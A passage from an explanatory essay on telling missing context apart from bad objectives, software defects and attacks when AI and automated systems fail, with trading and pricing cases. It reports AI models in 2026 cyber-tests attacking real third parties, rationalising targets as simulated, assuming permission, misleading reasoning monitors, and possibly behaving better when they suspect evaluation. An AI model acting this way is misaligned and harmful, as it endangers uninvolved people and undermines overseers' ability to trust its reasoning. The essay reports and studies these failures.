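A system with a known and correct objective can still do harm if its picture of the world is wrong. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study how accurate that picture has to be. They consider a decision-maker in a world of variables linked by cause and effect. When someone intervenes on some of the variables, the decision-maker learns what has changed but cannot retrain. They prove that if its regret stays low under every such intervention, its policy must contain an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The errors in that model shrink in proportion to the regret and vanish if the choices are optimal.

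In their proof, Richens and Everitt vary the mixture of interventions to find the point at which the best action changes, much as the engineer lowers the chance of overpayment until A stops. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret actions.

Their example is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has already had a certain treatment. The doctor's goal is the same, but the symptoms may now mean something different. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical program with the right objective but without that knowledge would make mistakes in the new ward.

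The theorem requires the utility function to be known, so it does not distinguish A from C. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the same condition. The theorem also requires that the best policy depend on the state of the world and that the decision not change the variables that determine its utility. The proof excludes a few finely balanced worlds, such as those where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. The most demanding condition is low regret under all possible local changes and mixtures of them. Few real systems face anything like that range. A program that only has to work in one office could do well with a crude model, and Richens and Everitt expect narrower robustness to require less causal knowledge.

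A medical example in Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, shows that different causal models can lead to opposite choices even when the objective is the same. A program chooses between two treatments after learning how each affects patients and how the results correlate with blood pressure. Then patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit all the program's data from before the change. In one, the second treatment is better, working for 80 per cent of these patients against 20 per cent for the first. In the other, the first is better, working for 80 per cent against 40 per cent for the second.

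An outsider who has watched the program perform perfectly cannot tell which model it uses. Bellot and colleagues show that the outsider can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new setting, particularly if its conditions were common in the old setting. But if the program may also have an internal goal with no known connection to the measured one, the outsider cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour. As in the debt example, uncertainty about the program's objective makes it harder to learn about its beliefs.

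Later work looks at new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can carry out long sequences of sub-goals. If an agent's success rate is always at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible, for sequences of up to n sub-goals, an observer can estimate the probability P of any one-step change in the environment with an error of at most

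√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a change that happens half the time, with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for 50 sub-goals and 0.03 for 500. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no such model, so the theorem has little relevance to a program that settles one debt at a time.

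The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which a narrow-model system does not. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes this assumption and also allows agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the goals in Cifuentes's version are still fully observed, and uses a different approach for agents with partial information. For these agents, different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, as happened with the wheel sensors in the simplified Warsaw case. Good performance therefore no longer shows how the hidden world works, but it does show that the agent keeps enough memory to separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

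Nayebi's result assumes only low average regret over a set of tasks, which is closer to how people test real systems. But an agent doesn't need to make distinctions that its tasks never test. A debt program could therefore score well on every case its builders tried and still lack a distinction that matters for claimants whose cases differ from those.

### What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

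Richens and Everitt's result supports improving what a system knows. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The robot then keeps improving the world, as measured by that objective, for as long as it can. The model contains no uncertainty, so a missing fact cannot explain any failure.

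Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with five units of each. An objective that counts only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

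Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, fully optimising any incomplete objective that rewards more of the attributes it mentions will eventually push the person's true utility below any given level, however low. The second condition matters in practice because if an omitted attribute can't get much worse than it is now, the loss from ignoring it may be small.

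Giving the recommender accurate measurements of diversity and well-being would not help, because its objective gives them no weight. Better knowledge can even make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if a system plans with a biased reward, a more accurate model of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Missing information still plays a part earlier, when the designers write the objective. In the example, they know they care about well-being but leave it out because it is extremely hard to measure. The objective is wrong because they lacked a measurement, and a new sensor would help only once someone rewrote the objective to use it. One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies also depends on information. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, gains by its own objective become real gains, but it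 then has to track things its objective ignores. The other remedy is to let people revise the objective regularly, which works if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for them to respond.

### The wrong goal from the right score

Systems that learn from data can fail in a way that does not fit neatly under P or U. Even if engineers score a system correctly during training, it may learn to pursue something else that earned the same score. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still navigate competently, but it went to the wrong place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward in this experiment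 had always been for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the failure as an agent behaving as if it maximises one reward in every environment, when that behaviour maximises the intended reward only in the training environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that is especially hard to explain by a missing fact. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time, and in training it had a partner that always knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this partner and was penalised repeatedly, although the reward was one of its inputs. In another test, the researchers showed the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities to ask the user about. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?", although the question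 already gave it both numbers.

Objective misspecification does not fit the sphere case either, because the makers gave the agent a correct scoring rule. The agent's failure was also not a simple loss of ability. Shah and colleagues count that as a different kind of failure, which occurred when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck. They reserve "goal misgeneralisation" for a system that could do the intended task with a little tuning but competently does a different one.

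Someone could still describe the sphere agent as having the right goal and a false belief that its partner knows the way. The penalties count against this, because an agent that wanted reward and could learn from experience should have stopped following. But an agent with the right goal and a belief fixed by training would behave just as the sphere agent did, which is the same problem as with A and C. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the failure through behaviour, so that the label does not require the system to represent a goal internally. This makes the label usable, but it leaves open whether the error inside the system is more like a wrong P or a wrong U.

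The repairs look more like supplying information, but to the training process rather than the running system. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game with apples, monsters and shields, using 25-step episodes in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, although only apples earned points. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a more general repair. Training usually maximises average performance, and rare cases in which the right and wrong goals diverge barely affect the average. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible under that kind of training but not under training that minimises the worst expected regret across environments. In grid-world experiments,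 existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than ordinary training with randomised environments, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

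## Tests that identify a cause, and their limits

An investigator who can only watch a system often can't tell whether it has a wrong belief or a wrong objective. But many investigators can run the same decision again with one thing changed and see whether the harmful action still happens. Each of the four explanations predicts that a different change will prevent that action.

### Changing one thing at a time

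In the *information test*, the investigator supplies the missing fact and leaves the objective, the code and other people's behaviour unchanged. At the care-home door, the investigator would tell the machine that the password does not belong to the resident typing it. If the door now stays locked, the failure was context ignorance.

The door that shut out the paramedics would fail this test, because it would keep them out even if it had data showing they were outside. The useful experiment is to replace the objective and keep the data the same. If the door opens once the owners have rewritten their requirement, the original requirement was wrong. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on a health-care program by changing the quantity it predicts.

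To test whether a defect caused the harm, engineers repair the program to match its specification and rerun it. The door that compared only four characters of the password stops admitting strangers once it compares all of them. If the harm continues after the repair, the defect may not have caused it, because most large programs contain bugs unrelated to the accident under investigation.

Removing the adversary means replaying the events without the attacker's deliberate actions. If the thief never phones, the employee keeps the password secret and the door works. Almost any attack will give a positive result, so the test shows who set off the failure but reveals little about the weakness the attacker used. The information test would also give a positive result in this case, since a machine that could identify who was typing would keep the door locked.

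Any of these experiments can mislead if the change is badly chosen. Switching the machine off stops the harm, and giving it the final answer often does too, as the debt example showed, but neither result identifies the cause. A full replay is also sometimes impossible. For example, a log records how a pricing program responded to last night's riders and drivers, but not how those people would have responded to a different price.

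### Surge pricing in the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took 18 people hostage in a café in central Sydney. As police closed streets and people tried to get away, software at the ride-hailing company Uber automatically raised fares in the area through *surge pricing*, which multiplies the normal fare when ride requests outnumber the available cars. News outlets reported fares of up to four times the normal rate, with a minimum of A$100. Uber's Sydney office explained on Twitter that fares had gone up "to encourage more drivers to come online". After a public outcry the company made rides out of the area free and refunded people who had paid the higher fares. It later apologised for not stopping the surge at once.

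The algorithm had no information about the siege, but adding it would not have lowered the price, so the information test is negative. The rule's objective was to balance supply and demand, and its inputs accurately showed that many people wanted to leave and there were too few cars. News of a siege would have implied even more passengers and even fewer drivers, so a rule with that objective should have kept the price the same or raised it.

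Uber's staff came close to running the test themselves. Whoever wrote the tweet knew about the siege and still defended the higher fares. The company gave way after learning from the public's reaction what people expected of a transport company in an emergency, which is a fact about the objective.

One can object that Uber balanced supply and demand only as a means to long-term profit. If so, the missing fact mattered, because a program that pursued long-term profit and knew about the siege would have held fares down to avoid a scandal. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether "the system's own objective" means the rule that the software ran or the purpose of the company that wrote it. The definition of context ignorance refers to the system, which favours the first reading and therefore objective misspecification. Uber also already knew that balancing the market could be the wrong goal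 in an emergency, because in July 2014 it had agreed with New York's attorney general to cap surge prices at such times.

Yet a better objective would not have been enough by itself. To apply a rule against surge pricing in emergencies, Uber's program also needed information that there was an emergency, because data on requests and cars alone would look much the same during a siege as at the end of a concert. The alternative was a permanent cap, which needs no extra information but would probably attract fewer drivers on every busy night.

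### When there is nowhere to put the fact

Nobody could have told the pricing rule about the siege, because the program had no input for such a fact and no instruction that used one. The computer at Thule likewise had no input that could express "that is the moon". Fixed-rule systems are often like this. To supply the missing fact, an engineer has to add an input and write a rule for it. The information test then changes both the system's information and its specification, so someone who thinks that every missing fact is really a bad specification can claim a positive result as support.

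Some systems allow a cleaner test because they already have an input for the relevant fact. In the simplified Warsaw design, the wheel signal represents the aircraft moving on the runway. An investigator can set that signal to "turning" while the simulated aircraft slides over the water, and the software will then allow reverse thrust. This corrects an existing input without adding a new one, so the specification stays the same. A debt program with a field for each fortnight's earnings can be tested just as easily by entering the true figures.

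An investigator can therefore begin by correcting any inaccurate input. If the harm stops, the rules were good enough and the system lacked a fact. If every input was already accurate, as in Sydney, the investigator has to imagine what rule the designers would have written had they thought of the missing fact. Records make this less of a guess. The Air Force asked for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors, so it would surely have wanted to reject the moon too. Uber's agreement in New York suggests that its designers would have capped fares, but the agreement is evidence about the company's purposes, not about the rule that ran in Sydney.

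### Sorting errors by whether the text was enough

Language models largely avoid this difficulty, because anyone can add a sentence to the input without writing a rule for using it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied question-answering systems that search for relevant documents and pass them to a model with the question. They asked whether wrong answers arise because the documents lack the necessary information or because the model fails to use it.

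Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the country clear. They sorted questions in bulk with Gemini 1.5 Pro, after checking it against human labels on 115 difficult examples and finding it 93 per cent accurate.

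The tested models often gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, the strongest models still gave right answers 35 to 62 per cent of the time, sometimes from what they had learned in training and sometimes, perhaps, by guessing at a yes-or-no question. In these systems, then, whether an answer is right or wrong doesn't establish whether a fact was missing from the context.

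Errors with a sufficient context are mostly not context ignorance, since the model had what it needed. The exception is a text containing a false answer, which the definition still counts as sufficient. Errors with an insufficient context might be context ignorance, but the model might have gone wrong anyway. Sorting the errors isn't enough to find out, because someone would have to supply the missing text and ask again. Joren and colleagues found it hard to determine the source of the error in many of the cases where the model failed despite sufficient context.

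Supplying a missing fact before asking again could change both the information a model has and how readily it answers, which complicates the test. Joren and colleagues compared models with and without documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100 per cent of questions without documents and 18.6 per cent with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent. The researchers suggest that any extra text may make a model more confident. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

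### A model that called its targets simulated

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs a model acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

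In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had no part in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character, which looks like context ignorance. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

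Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran something very close to the information test. They started with the summary of earlier work that a model relies on when its full record grows too long. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued its task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, in a simulator with no internet connection. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

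With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. That section was an order, so the drop does not show that the model had lacked a fact.

Mythos 5 also had poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification. The most common, in 90 per cent of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, the model took the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although that was the real date. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that the exercise had to be solvable, so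 the maintainer must be part of it. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, whereas one would expect some innocent mistakes to support the opposite conclusion.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but admit that their evidence is indirect. A direct question may also draw attention to harm that the model would otherwise overlook. If so, a correct answer shows that the model could use the fact, but not that it was using it while it worked. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions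 in just three of the models.

Missing context still cannot explain the behaviour after 16 clarifications, because by then Mythos 5 had the fact. But the test does not prove that Mythos 5's objective was wrong, because a belief that no evidence could change would produce the same behaviour, as with the sphere agent.

### When the testers gave false information

Ignorance is a more plausible excuse in the incidents that Anthropic analysed in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). Several Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In July Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

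Anthropic's researchers edited the records of the incidents at chosen points and sampled what the model did next. At one of these points, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet might be real in about 11 per cent of samples, and in about 88 per cent when the researchers gave it stronger signs of a real environment. It acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time either way. When the researchers stated flatly that the host was on the public internet, no sample continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The information test therefore partly succeeds in this incident, but only when the researchers stated the fact too plainly for the model to explain it away.

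Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly in other circumstances. When the researchers showed each piece of output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, the copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, about 1 per cent of the model's actions included a clear statement that the system was real. The rate at which the model acknowledged possible harm also rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the researchers described a follow-up question as a private note.

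Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one in the exercise, but assumed it had permission to attack. Adding a registration record showing that the company was long established only reduced the rate at which the model acted against it from 69 to 67 per cent. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. An investigator who supplied only the registration record would have wrongly concluded that information made no difference.

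That result supports context ignorance better than anything in the Mythos 5 replays, but a notice forbidding access gives an order as well as a fact. The model could also have worked out the answer from the information it already had. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that permission covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the permission did not.

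The position of a statement also matters. A reminder of the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing in the record, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. This may partly explain why AISI's clarifications, which sat in a summary of past work, had less effect than Anthropic's flat statement in the latest output.

A model's claim that it lacked information is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Changing the information given to the model and observing what it does is a better test than asking it what it believed.

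The researchers ran these replays in simulations for safety, so a statement such as "this person is real" was false, and a model that detected this would have some reason to ignore it. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In 89 per cent of its runs on a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, its output included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

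A model that realises its conduct is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models attacked far less often and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised the evaluation. In AISI's scenarios, the possibility of being evaluated came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, so this doubt affects its results less.

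### Accidents with several causes

Another of Anthropic's incidents shows that looking for a single cause can be misleading. An internal research model lost access to its target and began attacking unrelated systems, until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed the task from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of samples. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that the environment was real, it backed off every time. In another experiment, they told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

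A clearer belief, a different incentive or a correct network setting might each have prevented the harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on another factor. He says the year's incidents at several organisations involved different failures, but nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1990 why analysts disagree in this way. A chain of events has no natural beginning, so analysts trace it backwards until they run out of information, reach something familiar that seems to explain the accident, or find something they know how to fix. Analysts with different knowledge and remedies stop in different places. A programmer might stop at a missing input, while an auditor might continue to the manager who approved the design.

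The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene, small failures that would be harmless separately will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they result from the structure of the system. If he is right, sorting them into bugs, bad objectives and missing facts overlooks that structure, which matters most.

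Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as a chain that runs through the system's design, the conditions the system meets and its errors in understanding or deciding. They accept that these categories overlap. For example, developers might deal with a badly specified reward by redesigning it or by explaining the task more clearly. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That advice is sensible for preventing the next incident, but it makes the category depend on the available remedies, so it can't show whether missing context is a separate cause.

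A better answer comes from philosophers who define causes as difference-makers, meaning things without which the harm would not have happened. One accident can have many such causes, just as a fire needs both oxygen and a match. Missing context can therefore be one cause among several, as long as supplying the fact would have prevented the harm with everything else unchanged. Rasmussen's point still explains why reports emphasise different causes, but where an analyst chooses to stop does not change the result of a replay.

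### When two errors combine

Correcting one error at a time is a less reliable way to find a cause when either of two errors is enough to produce the harm. Suppose the debt program from the earlier example has both A's error and B's, so it puts the chance of overpayment at 0.95 instead of 0.5 and scores a wrongful recovery at −0.5 instead of −9. If an engineer corrects only one number, the program still recovers the money because of the other. Testing each correction separately therefore identifies neither error as a cause, even though both numbers are wrong.

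By contrast, smaller errors, such as a chance of 0.8 and a score of −3, would each be harmless alone but together lead to a wrongful recovery. Correcting either error prevents the recovery, so both tests are positive. In the table, the program recovers the money whenever the value is above zero.

| Errors | Value with both errors | Only the chance corrected | Only the score corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
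| Large: 0.95 and −0.5 | 0.925 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Small: 0.8 and −3 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

With the large errors, investigators have to test repairs in combination. Correcting both numbers gives −4, and the program stops. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation allows for such cases because, roughly, a factor can be a cause if it makes a difference once something else has changed. Here, the chance of overpayment makes a difference after someone has corrected the score. Uber's failure in Sydney was similar, because neither news of the siege nor a rule about emergencies would have lowered fares on its own.

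Investigators may also want to know how much each error contributed. One method uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. The investigator imagines making the repairs in every possible order. A repair's share is the extra harm it prevents when its turn comes, averaged over all those orders.

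With the small errors, whichever repair comes first prevents the wrongful recovery and gets 1, and the other gets 0. Each repair therefore gets a half when averaged over the two possible orders. With the large errors, the first repair gets 0 and the second gets 1, so each again averages a half. Although the shares are identical, the advice should be different, because an agency with the small errors could make whichever repair is cheaper, whereas an agency with the large ones has to make both.

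Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that does distinguish these cases. It counts how many other things would have to change before a factor made a difference, adds one, and divides 1 by the result. Each small error scores 1, because correcting it is enough to change the outcome. Each large error scores a half, because correcting it makes a difference only once the other is corrected.

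Shapley values are more useful when repairs prevent different amounts of harm. Suppose an agency wrongly demands money from 100 people. Better records alone would spare 40 of them, better scoring alone would spare 20, and both together would spare 90. Better records therefore spare 40 people if they are added first and 70 if they are added second, and their Shapley value is the average, 55. Better scoring spares 20 or 50, which averages 35. These values add up to the 90 people spared, but they depend on which repairs the investigator chose to consider, so Rasmussen's problem remains. If someone adds a third repair, such as having a person check each letter, the first two values can change even though the original failure has not.

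### How accurately anyone can find the failing step

These calculations assume that someone knows what would have happened after each repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can judge this for teams of AI agents that take turns working on a question. They define a *decisive error* as an action that, if corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned failure into success. If a record contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

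That rule gives a single answer by convention, and it can only identify a step in the record as the cause, so it misses causes that came before the record began. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions for some of AISI's challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. The testers made that mistake before any model had acted.

Zhang and colleagues collected failures from 127 agent systems, and three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours identifying the agent and step responsible. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations and settled those by discussion. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. On a more complex, hand-designed system, no method identified the right step in more than 8.77 per cent of cases.

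Those methods used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The experts' uncertainty is harder to remove. People agreed on the dataset's correct answers by reading the records, not by rerunning the tasks with one step corrected. Even an answer that names the right step may not identify the kind of cause. When an agent searched the web and did not find the fact it needed, the experts had to visit the same websites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Websites change, so a later investigator may not be able to repeat that check.

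## Trading failures: defects, manipulation and missing market knowledge

Trading firms and exchanges time-stamp almost everything they do, so investigators can often establish which data a program had when it acted. This makes some tests of cause easier in trading than elsewhere. Other tests are only thought experiments, because investigators can't rerun the market with different orders.

### A router that lost count

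Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

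Knight's order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges to fill them. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program, after which Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled, and Knight did not retest it.

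In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace the older Power Peg code and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

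The evidence for a software defect is unusually good because the failure depended on which code each server ran. The other seven servers, which had the new code, handled orders with the same flag on the same morning without trouble. Knight's staff then tried to stop the losses by removing the new code from those seven servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

But the failure also meets the information test. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, and the defect did its damage by keeping this information from the router. With a working count, Power Peg would have stopped after filling each order. The missing count fits the definition of context ignorance exactly, because each further order was wrong by the router's own objective.

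The definition therefore covers some ordinary bugs. Context ignorance is a separate cause only if the fact is also missing when the program works as specified. Power Peg's design included the count, so a program at Knight that met its specification would have had it. The radar at Thule, by contrast, could have met its specification and still not identified the moon.

Leveson says she has never seen an accident caused by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Knight looks like an exception, but she could reply that its requirements were far from complete. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its computers also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. According to the SEC's announcement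 (2013), its case was about missing controls of this kind, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle it.

An earlier loss at Knight is a better example of context ignorance. In October 2011 the firm used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning a trading desk mistakenly kept using the data to generate automated price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC describes no fault in the quoting program, which would presumably have quoted sensible prices if it had received real data. The case closely resembles the 1979 false alarm from a training tape, though it can also be called a staff error.

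In response, Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and made the program stop quoting after a single trade. The checklist helps the program get the right facts, and stopping after one trade limits the damage it can do without them. But the regulator complained that Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

### Nine per cent of volume

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour. No news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes.

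The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Their staffs published their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes them at length. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

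Under this rule, if 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. That is close to its average rate over the first 13 minutes, when it sold about 35,000. If volume doubled, it would try to sell 5,400, even if the extra volume came from other traders selling too. By 2:45 p.m., buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

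The rule uses volume to measure how much selling the market can absorb. But volume includes contracts that traders buy and pass on seconds later, so it does not show how many contracts traders are willing to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who acted as middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, Waddell & Reed's requirement was to hedge its shares at a tolerable cost, and its specification was the 9 per cent rule. The domain assumption connecting them was that high volume means plenty of willing buyers. This had probably been true enough in the past. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* notes that the company had made similar trades for decades, and calls the order large but basically unremarkable.

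Data showing that prices were collapsing would not have stopped the program, because its rule ignored prices. Prices were public, so the company could have set a limit below which the program would stop selling. The program therefore resembles the Ariane 5 software, which had the velocity data it needed but no suitable rule for using them. Assuming the company cared what price it got, the case is better evidence of objective misspecification than of context ignorance.

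INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, by the finance researcher Bart Zhou Yueshen, estimates that the sale cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million more than it should have. Yueshen describes the company as a victim of the crash.

Yueshen's research with Albert Menkveld also suggests that a less obvious fact was missing, namely that E-minis had become cut off from a related market. The E-mini trades in Chicago, while SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades on the stock exchanges. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen found that this link broke down just before the crash, so a seller of E-minis could reach only buyers in Chicago. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. The volume rule had no input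 for this, but a person who knew about it might well have waited.

The official figures are compatible with this explanation. The program had sold fewer than half its contracts by the time of the pause, and prices recovered while it continued to sell, so its selling was not enough to push prices down under all conditions. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, call their evidence for the broken link only "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

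Some traders may not even have known the current price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of some SPY trades became increasingly delayed from about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required those trades to be labelled late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders who saw unreliable prices may sensibly have stopped buying. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and cannot say whether the delays helped to cause the crash or resulted from the frantic trading.

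If the delays did help cause it, they complicate the advice that a system should stop acting when it lacks a fact. Each program that stopped buying protected its owner, but together their withdrawal left the market without the buyers it needed.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied how intermediaries traded during the crash, and don't dispute that the sell program triggered it. As prices fell, the fastest intermediaries, high-frequency traders, bought and sold in much the same pattern as on the previous three days, while slower market makers changed theirs. This counts against the idea that the fast programs collectively malfunctioned and suggests that they applied their usual rules in very unusual conditions, though it can't show what any single program did. The paper also isn't independent support for the regulators' report, which drew partly on an early version of its analysis.

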